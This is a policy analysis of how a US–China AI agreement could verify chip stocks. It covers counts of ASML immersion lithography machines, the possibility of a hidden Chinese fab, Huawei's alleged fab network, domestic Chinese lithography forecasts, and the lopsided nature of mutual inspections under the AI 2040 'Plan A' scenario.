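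Immersion machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns. To make 7-nanometre chips, a fab sends each wafer through them many times. The number of machines it needs is

machines = wafers a month × immersion passes per wafer ÷ passes per machine a month

ASML's NXT:1980Di, a scanner China has bought in large numbers, can process 275 wafers an hour, according to *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016). Running without a break, it would make about 200,000 passes a month. Allowing a quarter of that time for repairs and delays leaves 150,000.

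The number of passes per wafer is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which a 7-nanometre process without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines needs about 19 masks for its finest patterns, up to the second layer of wiring. Each mask means one pass, and other layers add more. If we assume 40 passes per wafer, one machine could handle 3,750 wafers a month, and SMIC would need only 16 machines for its estimated 60,000 wafers a month.

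The table also shows a slow case, in which each machine works at half that rate and each wafer needs 60 passes. Both cases assume 910C dies, an 18 percent die yield and an 80 percent packaging yield.

| Uncounted machines | Wafers a month, fast case | H100e a year | Wafers a month, slow case | H100e a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,750 | 207,000 | 1,250 | 69,000 |
| 2 | 7,500 | 415,000 | 2,500 | 138,000 |
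| 5 | 18,750 | 1.0 million | 6,250 | 346,000 |
| 10 | 37,500 | 2.1 million | 12,500 | 691,000 |

Even in the slow case, a single uncounted machine could exceed Plan A's allowance within a year. The assumed yield of 18 percent may also be too low. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's defect density near 0.14 per square centimetre, about half the density used to calculate that yield. The Poisson model would then give a yield of 39 percent, and the output in every row would more than double.

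In practice, the operators of a secret fab would want at least two immersion machines, so that one breakdown didn't stop production. They would also need simpler lithography machines for the coarser layers and a supply of memory for the accelerators. These requirements make the project harder, but the main difficulty for inspectors is still that they have to find just one or two immersion machines.

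### How many machines China has

ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, based on data from the toolmakers, puts China's share of ASML's immersion sales at 26 percent in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. China therefore bought about 90 of the machines in 2024. That year it nearly tripled its orders for one model, the NXT:1980i, because export rules barred only certain fabs from buying it.

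The AI Futures Project counts about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024. The count probably includes only immersion machines, since 2024 accounts for half of it and China also bought most of the simpler DUV machines that ASML sold. If China took between a third and a half of ASML's immersion machines in 2025, it imported roughly 225 to 245 from 2021 through 2025, plus some before 2021 and some this year.

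Japanese companies add little to this. Nikon, the only other commercial maker of immersion machines, had 1.3 percent of the market in 2024, or about two machines worldwide if the share refers to units. But Nikkei reports that many Chinese production lines use older Nikon machines, so an inspectorate would still want Nikon's records.

An inspectorate could draw up a balance for machines like the one for chips:

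missing machines = (foreign machines delivered + machines made in China − exports − scrapped machines) − machines found

One missing immersion machine would be about 0.4 percent of the total. Detecting so small a gap is demanding, but these machines are far easier to count than accelerators. Each one weighs many tonnes and needs a special floor, and its maker knows its serial number. Inspectors could finish the count in months if China let them into every chip plant, including those that make memory and older processors. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) gives the size of the whole fleet at that time, but most of those machines were not immersion equipment.

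Counting the immersion lithography machines would show only where they are. SMIC needs about 16 of them for its advanced chips in the fast case, and most of the others make memory or older chips that also require immersion. Inspectors inside each plant would have to check whether its declared machines are being secretly used to make accelerators.

A fab could plausibly claim that it had dismantled a machine for parts, since the Chinese team that built a prototype EUV machine used parts from old ASML machines. Inspectors should then ask for the projection lens. A machine rebuilt from parts would still need one, and ASML gets all its lenses from the German company Zeiss, so a list of lenses would be harder to falsify than a list of machines.

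ASML could also help before any treaty exists by publishing a hash of its delivery list now and opening the list to inspectors later. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the list. Cankaya points out in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that a hash is more credible if a company publishes it before the stakes become extreme.

### Installation and servicing records

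A delivery record gives the address where ASML's engineers installed a machine, but the owner may move it. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala warn in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024) that a buyer can have equipment delivered to a warehouse and later move it to any fab.

Service records give more recent evidence, because lithography machines regularly need parts, software and repairs. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, so some of the paperwork links parts to particular plants. If nobody had asked ASML to service a machine it delivered for two years, inspectors would have reason to visit.

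The check has weakened, though. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Financial Times story that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, well enough to keep making 7-nanometre chips. ASML would have no record of that work.

The committee also found that US officials struggle to establish where chipmaking equipment ends up. It quotes a letter in which members of Congress wrote that visits need permission from the Chinese authorities, "can take weeks or months to arrange", and take place under security escort. A fab could move a lithography machine in that time. China has little reason to welcome these export-control visits, and a treaty could require faster access, but the current limits are a fair guide to what China accepts today.

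American policy may eliminate the servicing evidence. The MATCH Act would ban the servicing of immersion machines at SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory company YMTC. It was still a bill in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. The ban might work well as an export control. Patel and colleagues thought that cutting off sales and service completely could leave existing fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". A certifier would have fewer working machines to account for, but ASML's engineers would no longer see the ones that still worked.

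### The alleged Huawei network

The best-known allegations of hidden chipmaking in China concern Huawei. Patel and colleagues describe a network of fabs and equipment companies that Huawei controls through separate firms, with state support. When the United States restricts one firm, another can keep buying equipment. Pengjin, an unrestricted start-up, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced logic. Another unrestricted company, Pensun, had a new fab next to one of SMIC's.

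Patel and colleagues also report that SMIC has connected two of its fabs by a "wafer bridge", an overhead track that automatically carries wafers between the buildings. The United States restricts sales to one building, which makes advanced chips, but allowed the other to import equipment for making older chips. With the bridge, SMIC could process wafers from the restricted fab on machines in the unrestricted one. Patel and colleagues clearly think this happens, but they infer it from the layout and the incentives.

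The table separates what public records support from what nobody has shown.

| Claim | Public basis | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|
| One Shenzhen state company owns the chipmakers SwaySure, PST and PXW and the toolmaker SiCarrier | The House committee's review of company records | How far the state directs their production |
| Huawei controls the network | Press reports, SemiAnalysis and the House committee | The extent of its control; Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier |
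| A wafer bridge joins two SMIC fabs | SemiAnalysis's description of the site | That restricted wafers use the other fab's machines |
| Huali is preparing a 7-nanometre line at its Shanghai fab | A Reuters report that the House committee cites | Who supplied the equipment |

The United States put PXW on its main export blacklist in 2022 and SwaySure and PST in 2024. The listings show the US government's view of these companies, but they are not court findings.

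All these plants have known addresses, and analysts found several of them on satellite images. Huawei allegedly hid who controlled the plants and what they were for. The allegations are therefore weak evidence that China could hide a whole fab, but fairly good evidence that an advanced line could start up inside or beside a plant that officially makes something else. Huali is a useful example because neither the United States nor its allies had restricted the fab by the time the committee wrote.

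Patel and colleagues conclude that export officials should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. A certifier should similarly inspect two buildings as one plant if a track, tunnel or shared warehouse connects them. Even a plant that declares only older chips should have to show its immersion machines.

### China's own lithography machines

No foreign company can confirm one term in the machine balance, the number of machines made in China. Until recently that number was close to zero. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company, had begun producing immersion machines (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). The company's name comes from one anonymous source. The Information had earlier reported plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for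 customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported a day later that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. They are meant for making 28-nanometre chips, which are several generations behind SMIC's best, and fabs are still testing them. Reuters' source also expected more testing and considered the machines far behind ASML's.

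China's lithography machines may not be wholly Chinese either. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into a machine that Yuliangsheng helped to develop. Yuliangsheng's staff have since joined Aishengna, according to Reuters. The machine reportedly uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, a count of Zeiss lenses would cover some Chinese machines too. Huawei is coordinating the effort, funding suppliers, and testing the machine on its own production lines and at SMIC.

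That dependence may not last. In November 2026, the older toolmaker SMEE announced that Chinese suppliers provided more than 90 percent of the key components in its latest wafer-printing machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE has mostly sold less advanced equipment, so the figure may not apply to immersion machines. The remaining components could also include the hardest to make.

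EUV machines are further off. A government project in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025. It produces EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters revealed the project that December. Rumours that Huawei would mass-produce EUV machines in 2026 never had a confirmed source.

### Competing dates

Forecasts differ by a decade or more, partly because they refer to different achievements.

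| Source | Immersion machines | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| Yuliangsheng's reported target | Mass production for 28-nanometre chips as early as 2027 | |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in 2028 to 2031 | Unlikely before about 2036 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Chinese government target for EUV, as reported | | Chips in 2028; insiders thought 2030 more realistic |
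| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7-nanometre production in 2032 to 2038 | Large-scale 5-nanometre production in 2037 to 2044 |

The EUV target comes from Reuters' reporting, which Pao (2025) summarises in *Made-in-China EUV machine targets AI chip output by 2028*. TrendForce reports the UBS forecast.

The AI Futures Project gets its dates from ASML's history. One method matches the Chinese immersion prototype of 2025 to ASML's machines of 2007. From then, ASML took eight years to sell a machine that could make 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC took 11 to start making them commercially. Adding those periods to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second method uses the time the whole industry took. Counting about 30 years from SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032, and counting about 27 years from its first DUV machine in 2011 gives 2038.

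Both methods rely on the experience of one company, ASML. China can skip ASML's dead ends, hire its former employees and take its machines apart, and AI may speed up the research. But Chinese fabs have been reluctant to use domestic machines, and Chinese suppliers are less experienced than Zeiss. The forecast is from June 2026, a month before the news that Aishengna had five machines being tested, but that news doesn't contradict it.

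Commercial production is probably the wrong milestone for a certifier, though, because a secret project might use machines too slow for an ordinary fab. Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* estimates that a Chinese immersion machine probably prints only a handful of wafers an hour, while a commercial machine needs to print about a hundred. At 10 wafers an hour and 40 passes per wafer, one machine could process about 137 wafers a month, enough for 7,600 H100e a year. Six machines could exceed Plan A's allowance, and the 25 planned by the end of 2027 could make about 190,000 H100e a year.

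Those figures assume that the machines can print 7-nanometre patterns, which nobody has publicly shown. Repeated passes must line up within a few nanometres, and a fast-moving wafer leaves behind water droplets that spoil the alignment. A secret fab could run its machines slowly to reduce that problem and accept a very low yield, so such a fab could become possible years before the dates at the bottom of the table.

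### Could a country copy the supply chain in secret?

MIRI argues that a country would find it hard to replicate the AI chip supply chain in secret because the chain is so narrow and technically difficult. It also wants tighter limits on sales of chipmaking equipment than on sales of chips, because chips are useful for a few years but a fab can keep making new ones for much longer.

The argument is strong for nearly every country. Saudi Arabia, for example, could not build an advanced fab without ASML's machines, so ASML would know about any such fab. The argument also holds for China in one sense, since no Chinese company has yet shown that it can replace them in advanced production.

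The opposing view is that a fab is hard to hide only while the key machines are foreign. Once Aishengna or a successor can make good immersion machines with Chinese lenses, a state could order a few extra and send them to an undeclared plant without causing any discrepancy in ASML's records. This seems right for the 2030s, and perhaps the late 2020s.

MIRI's argument is also weaker for China today than it looks, because much of it describes Nvidia's supply chain. SMIC makes accelerators without EUV, and China already has more than 200 foreign immersion machines. A secret fab would need one or two ASML machines, borrowed from a declared plant or left off the declaration, but China would not have to replicate ASML's technology.

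Inspections would therefore be easier if they began before China makes many immersion machines of its own. An inspectorate that started now could list every machine in the country with ASML's help, adding only a handful of domestic ones, and then station people at the factories that make more. If it started in 2032, it might find hundreds of Chinese-made machines and have only Chinese records of how many there should be.

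### Insiders and intelligence

People who work at a secret fab know it exists, even if the machine records show no sign of it. Baker and colleagues propose confidential whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. The first two need little new technology and could start early. How well they would work depends mainly on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

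Insiders should be more likely to expose a hidden fab than a hidden data centre, because a fab needs more people. If each insider independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent for a fab with 500 insiders and 22 percent for a data centre with 50. But if careful selection and the threat of prison reduce each person's chance to 0.05 percent, the figure for the fab also falls to 22 percent. And in practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since the same fear would silence everyone.

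China's lithography programme shows that secrets of this kind do get out. Although the EUV prototype was in a high-security laboratory, people familiar with it described it to Reuters. Another source identified Aishengna, which has no website. But the prototype had been complete for most of a year before the public learned of it, and nobody can list the projects that never leaked. The team also relied on former ASML employees, who may have had more contacts abroad than the staff of a purely domestic fab would.

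Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages, hacked files and human sources. Baker and colleagues note that this evidence is adversarial and hard for third parties to check. An American agency might refuse to reveal how it learned of a fab, and China could dismiss the accusation as a pretext for spying. A tip is most useful if it leads to a quick inspection, because a lithography machine found on site would be hard to explain away. Moving the machine and getting it working again takes weeks, so inspectors who arrived within a few days would probably still find it.

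### Chips that refuse forbidden work

Some proposals would avoid much of this counting by building the rules into the chips. A locked accelerator might be unable to join a large cluster without a licence from the inspectorate, or it might keep a record of its work that inspectors could check. If every accelerator in the world had such a lock, their locations would matter much less.

But a chip has the lock only if its maker puts it there. A government that built a secret fab to escape an agreement would leave it out, and locks on millions of accelerators in declared data centres would not restrict the unlocked ones. Cankaya therefore describes finding the hardware as "upstream of all the other verification challenges".

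Locks are another reason to find every fab, because a fab could add a hidden way to switch them off. Inspectors would need access to the plants that make locked chips, and they can visit only the plants they know about. Old accelerators without secure locks might need replacing, and until then they would be part of the same count.

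## Whether a US–China arrangement would be lopsided

China is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into SMIC unless it can send its own to American plants. Each government would then weigh what it learns against what it reveals, and either might reject the deal as one-sided. The United States could object that nobody outside China can confirm how many dies SMIC makes, and China could object that a 1 percent error in counting Nvidia's accelerators equals about three months of Huawei's output.

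### What the United States can't see

The United States has more influence over the world's chip suppliers than any other country has. It can order Nvidia and AMD to open their sales records, and its export controls have led TSMC, ASML, Samsung and SK Hynix to stop selling some products to China. With those companies' help, an inspector could count most of the foreign accelerators that reached China lawfully, but the companies don't know how many chips the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produces.

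By ChinaTalk's figures, lawful imports made up about a quarter of the computing power in mainland China at the end of 2025. A year later they are less than a fifth, because Chinese companies have added about 1.1 million H100e of their own. Suppliers' records also include the smuggled chips, but list them under the wrong owners. The smuggling cases that Epoch AI could document account for less than half of its median estimate of the total smuggled. TSMC's books set a limit on how many older Ascends Huawei could have built. For accelerators with SMIC dies, which are a growing share of the total, inspectors would have to rely entirely on what China told them.

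A lot of information about American compute is also public before any inspection. Companies tell shareholders how much they spend on accelerators, local governments publish plans for data centres, and former employees talk to reporters. Epoch AI could estimate CoreWeave's stock of accelerators to within about 3 percent from public information, while estimates of how many 910C chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of two. A treaty that gave both sides the same inspection rights would leave China with this information advantage.

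Secret production would also take a wider conspiracy on the American side. To hide a large batch of Nvidia accelerators, the US government would need Nvidia, TSMC, a memory maker and several server companies to falsify their records, and many of these companies are in Taiwan and South Korea. China could do the same with SMIC, CXMT, a packaging company and Huawei without telling anyone outside China. This is probably the best American argument, because it doesn't depend on how many chips either country has.

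### What China can't see

China has no legal power over Nvidia, and the foreign suppliers whose records it would need are mostly in places that rely on the United States for their defence. In the Astral Codex Ten essay on Plan A, Alexander writes that the companies and factories that matter are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". He means this as reassurance that the two governments can control the chip supply, but a Chinese official could read it as a reason to distrust TSMC's records.

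The US government doesn't have a full list of American accelerators either. The Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports, so it has no licence record when Nvidia sells chips to a company in Texas for use in Texas. China would have to ask for a register that doesn't yet exist, and American companies would have to compile it.

The United States makes chips as well as importing them. Intel has advanced fabs there, TSMC has a plant in Arizona, and Micron, one of the three established HBM makers, is an American company. As more of the supply chain moves to the United States, fewer foreigners would need to know about a secret batch of chips. Chinese inspectors would then have the same difficulty at Intel that American inspectors have at SMIC. They would also be unable to get ASML's help by pressuring the Dutch government.

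### One percent of Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about 23 million H100e in 2026 and Huawei to make 880,000. A 1 percent error would be 230,000 H100e for Nvidia and 8,800 for Huawei. If inspectors estimated both companies' output with the same percentage error, the uncertainty about Nvidia's output would be 26 times as large.

The uncertainty about Nvidia's output is large even compared with outside estimates of Huawei's. Huawei's reported production plan comes to at most 640,000 H100e, which is 240,000 below Epoch AI's estimate. An American analyst working from outside China might therefore be wrong about Huawei by roughly as many H100e as a Chinese inspector who had counted Nvidia's output to within 1 percent.

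The table shows how precisely inspectors would have to know each company's output to rule out the hidden stocks discussed earlier.

| Hidden stock to rule out | Largest error in Nvidia's 2026 output | Largest error in Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 320 H100e | 0.0014% | 0.04% |
| 5,000 H100e | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 42,000 H100e | 0.2% | 5% |
| 100,000 H100e | 0.4% | 11% |

Nvidia's output differs from America's intake, though, because many of its accelerators go to Europe, the Gulf and Asia, where they count toward other countries' chip balances. If, for illustration, 70 percent stayed in the United States, a 1 percent error would be 161,000 H100e. But Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and AMD sells some too, which would add to the American total. Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic computing power, so 1 percent of national output is nearer 11,000 H100e. These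 corrections change the ratio but don't make it small.

The assumption of equal precision is more doubtful. Nvidia's accelerators have serial numbers, and its suppliers and customers keep records, so inspectors with access to all these records might get the error down to 0.1 percent. Without access to SMIC, the error for Huawei could easily be 25 percent. The uncertainty would then be 23,000 H100e for Nvidia and 220,000 for Huawei, and the imbalance would be reversed. Access to SMIC therefore matters more than the size of the American stock.

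### How Plan A would count both sides

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an agreement that the US and China reach in 2029. The agreement would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

Both governments would first tell chip designers and fabs to ship only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to the other's plants. They would then look for existing chips. Alexander expects most of them to be in data centres too large to hide, and the rest to be traceable through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Finally, the governments would move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other side could install monitoring equipment and check that nobody had tampered with it. Alexander thinks this equipment could be ready in one to two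 years.

Alexander applies the project's estimate of 98.5 percent to both countries, but it seems more plausible for the United States. Nvidia's customer records don't show where Huawei's Ascend chips are, and TSMC's records end with the last die it made for Huawei. To find newer Chinese accelerators in smaller buildings, the auditors would need Huawei's own sales records, which the Chinese government could alter.

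The plan assumes that each side cheats as much as it can and hides the remaining 1.5 percent. In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and about half of that is used for AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 of the open projects' computing power. In the scenario, this is the main reason the covert project is expected to need more than a decade.

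A hidden project could still read everybody else's published research. The proposal is therefore to get most progress from adding chips instead of improving algorithms, because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried about a related case, in which American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories and someone discovers an extremely efficient algorithm. Both governments would know about it, and either could secretly run it on hidden chips. A percentage limit on hidden hardware would offer little protection in that case.

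Tracking would also become less useful as ordinary computers improved. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A warns that somebody might eventually gather enough consumer hardware to matter without being noticed. If production of consumer chips looked likely to double, the plan suggests capping it with tradable permits, redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI, or both. The authors expect that by 2040 better technology, including lie detectors, will make them very confident that no covert project exists, though lie detectors may not become that reliable.

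Since neither side could be sure of catching the other cheating, the plan adds a threat called "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would put new data centres where its rival could reach them, for example Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. A government that broke the agreement would risk having them destroyed. The threat is roughly equal if both countries have similar amounts at stake, but it doesn't extend to the hidden 1.5 percent, which a cheating government would be relying on.

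### Friedman's objections

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that inspectors can observe large data centres and chip plants more easily than software. But Friedman objects to calling the arrangement "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, and believe that the other wasn't using inspections to spy. For chips made in China, outsiders can't check that first declaration.

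Friedman also doubts the schedule. Plan A would put about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power under declaration and monitoring in roughly three years, but according to its own verification assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist. Core work on physical inspection and the integrity of reports either hasn't started or is behind schedule.

The larger complaint is about the terms of the deal. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman expects Washington to reject those terms. If the agreement preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as an attempt to contain China, enforced by inspectors. Counting compute more accurately would not resolve either objection, because the dispute is over which country ends up ahead.

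Plan A anticipates some of this. Its authors individually give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and they ask critics to compare it with the best existing plans and not with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy". Alexander reports that they think China would agree because it shares American worries about AI moving too fast and, since it is losing the race, would be better off with an enforced tie. This is a fair answer about Beijing, but it strengthens Friedman's point about Washington, because the United States would be giving up its lead.

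They don't expect the agreement to be permanent either. According to Friedman, they estimate a 48 percent chance that it will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6 percent a year, or 51 percent over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040. As precedents, Alexander mentions the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which "barely made it two years".

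If the arrangement collapsed, each country would still know what its inspectors had learned during years inside the other's plants, so the two would not be back where they started.

### When reassurance exposes

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control generally. Two rivals could usually save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each needs to monitor the other. That monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it threatens the inspected country's security. The paper's cases are Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

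Put simply, an agreement between the United States and China needs two conditions:

access the United States needs ≤ access China can safely give

access China needs ≤ access the United States can safely give

If either condition fails, there is no deal, even if both governments want one. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which announces a seminar by Vaynman, mentions that the information might harm a country by revealing its other capabilities or by revealing targets.

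In a fab, much of the evidence that proves compliance also does harm.

| What inspectors get | What it proves | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer counts | How many dies the fab could have made | How fast capacity is growing |
| Good and rejected dies | How many working dies exist | The fab's exact yield |
| List of lithography machines | That none is missing | Which parts and repairs to block next |
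| Photographs of wafers | Which ones carry accelerators | Customers, and possibly military designs |
| Addresses of plants | Where to send inspectors | Where to aim missiles |

Cameras can blur a circuit to hide its design, but inspectors who count the good dies and the rejects can still calculate the yield. Loosening the standard does little to hide it, because inspectors who only need to rule out 42,000 hidden H100e can re-test fewer rejects but still have to count them all.

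Under mutual inspections, China would mostly risk exposing its weakness, while the United States would mostly risk giving away technology. If American officials learned that only 18 percent of SMIC's large dies worked, they might decide they could get a better deal by waiting. Chinese inspectors in Arizona would see extreme-ultraviolet machines that China can't buy and is trying to copy.

Fabs are also a difficult case because inspecting one product exposes the others made there. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily outsiders can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can recognise an accelerator from its layout. But an advanced fab also makes phone processors, server chips and sometimes missile parts, which inspectors would see too. Missile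 factories were easier to inspect because they made little else that mattered.

### What China might accept

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports international cooperation on AI safety, but stresses national sovereignty and opposes using technological monopolies or coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI. Friedman describes official policy similarly and adds that the Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security. Chinese leaders might understand the risks of advanced AI and still prefer weaker systems they control to stronger ones that foreigners inspect.

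That makes SMIC about the worst place to begin. It is at the centre of China's self-reliance programme, and the United States is openly trying to limit what it can make. The two governments have found it easier to agree on principles that need no inspectors. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Friedman suggests starting with small steps, such as notifying each other of certain activities, allowing limited visits to declared civilian data centres, and easing export controls in return for cooperation. Easing export controls seems the most useful step for fabs, because knowing SMIC's yield would be less useful to American officials who had already agreed to ease them. For this to work, China would have to believe that the next Congress would keep the bargain.

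### Inspectors in each other's fabs

Even if each country could inspect the other's fabs, the arrangement would favor the United States. American inspectors could count SMIC's dies without relying on SMIC, which is possible only with access to Chinese fabs. But TSMC makes most of America's accelerators in Taiwan, so Chinese inspectors who could visit only American soil would miss most of the production they wanted to count. Taiwan's government has strong reasons to refuse them, because China claims the island and the fabs are part of Taiwan's security.

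South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have their own demands. Plan A describes worldwide participation as "surprisingly easy", while Friedman expects each supplier country to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and profits. A US–China deal can include TSMC only if Taiwan gets something from it.

Inspectors from third countries could solve the problem in Taiwan and ease it elsewhere. They could count SMIC's rejects and tell Washington only whether the declaration was correct, without revealing SMIC's yield. An inspectorate could also let countries reject individual inspectors, as the IAEA does. Finding inspectors would be difficult because most engineers who could spot a false wafer record have worked in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands or China, and one side or the other would suspect nearly all of them. The suspicion has some basis, since American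 newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Mixed teams might work better than neutral ones. If every team at SMIC and in Arizona included a Chinese, an American and a third-country inspector, no inspector could falsify a count alone. But they could not all be relied on to keep the yield secret, so the two countries would have to choose between trusting the count and keeping information about their fabs secret.

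### Equal numbers or equal percentages

The parties could also adjust how much each side may leave unaccounted for. Suppose the American stock is 30 million H100e, ten times China's 3 million. (The Chinese figure is the earlier estimate for December 2026. The American one is only for illustration.)

| Rule | Hidden H100e tolerated in the United States | Hidden H100e tolerated in China |
|---|---|---|
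| 1.5 percent of the country's own stock | 450,000 | 45,000 |
| The same number for both | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| 1.5 percent of the rival's stock | 45,000 | 450,000 |

Equal percentages of hidden compute would heavily favour the United States, even though they look fair. The 450,000 H100e that the United States could hide would equal 15 percent of China's declared stock, so China would be foolish to accept such terms.

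The last rule is reasonable if both countries keep developing AI. A secret project is dangerous when it can catch up with the other side's open projects, so the country with more declared chips can tolerate more hidden chips in the other country. But no American president could defend a treaty that let China hide ten times as much compute as the United States. The reasoning also fails under a halt, because neither country's declared chips would be training AI to stay ahead of a secret project.

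Setting the same absolute limit for both countries seems the best of the three options, because a cluster of 45,000 H100e can do the same work in either country. Inspectors would have to account for the American stock to within 0.15 percent and the Chinese stock to within 1.5 percent, so the stricter test would apply to the country with better outside records. That test would still be hard to meet, and American companies would have to register every accelerator, which they have never had to do.

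### A ledger at TSMC

China's doubts about the American stock are easier to resolve than American doubts about SMIC. Cankaya points out that fabs commonly burn an identifier into each die during testing, using tiny fuses that nobody can reset. The identifier typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package.

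TSMC almost certainly has a list of these identifiers. Cankaya proposes that it publish a hash of the list, as ASML could do for its deliveries, and a new hash whenever it adds a batch of chips. The hash reveals nothing about TSMC's customers or output. Inspectors with clearance could see the entries once there was an agreement. Because TSMC belongs to neither the United States nor China, neither country would have to take its rival's word for how many chips exist.

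China might not consider TSMC neutral. The hash proves that nobody has changed the list since publication, but not that the list was complete. Cankaya finds it far-fetched that TSMC would have left chips out years before anyone had a reason to hide them. That seems right for past production, but it is less convincing for chips TSMC makes after negotiations begin.

Ledgers at the memory makers would help here. Each Blackwell accelerator uses eight HBM stacks, so if TSMC left 100,000 accelerators off its list, the memory makers' lists would show 800,000 stacks not matched to any recorded accelerator. Two of the memory makers are South Korean, and to hide the gap the US government would have to persuade them to lie as well.

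But a ledger at TSMC would do almost nothing for the United States. It would show China how many accelerators the United States has, but new Ascend chips with SMIC dies and CXMT memory would not appear in the records of TSMC or the foreign memory makers. The ledger would make the arrangement more lopsided if it were adopted alone. It makes more sense as something the United States could offer in exchange for access to SMIC.

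### Starting before 2029

Waiting would make it harder for the United States to verify China's stock. At the end of 2026, about 2 million H100e of that stock will have come from Chinese designers. Even if domestic output stayed at this year's level, the domestic total would reach 4.2 million by the start of 2029, when Plan A's agreement begins, and inspectors would have to reconstruct that whole total from Chinese records. By then China may also have lithography machines that no foreign company can count.

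China could also become less interested in a deal if its chipmaking catches up, because a deal that keeps the two countries level appeals more to the one that is behind. The stock of AI chips in the United States is growing as well, which makes any fixed allowance harder to verify, but there will at least be records of those chips.

The usual reason for waiting, that the technology isn't ready, applies less to a chip count. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the tools for checking what running chips are doing aren't ready. To count chips, an inspector can read serial numbers in a rack that is switched off, and can seal a die bank without knowing anything about AI.

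Harack and colleagues also favour early work, arguing that research and policy changes made now can reduce the cost of later verification and the security worries about it. SMIC could take one such step without admitting outsiders, by publishing a hash of its production logs every month, much as Cankaya wants TSMC to do with its chip list. The hash would not reveal SMIC's yield or output. China could still enter false numbers from the start, but it would have to choose them before it knew what limit a treaty would set or which other records inspectors would compare them with.
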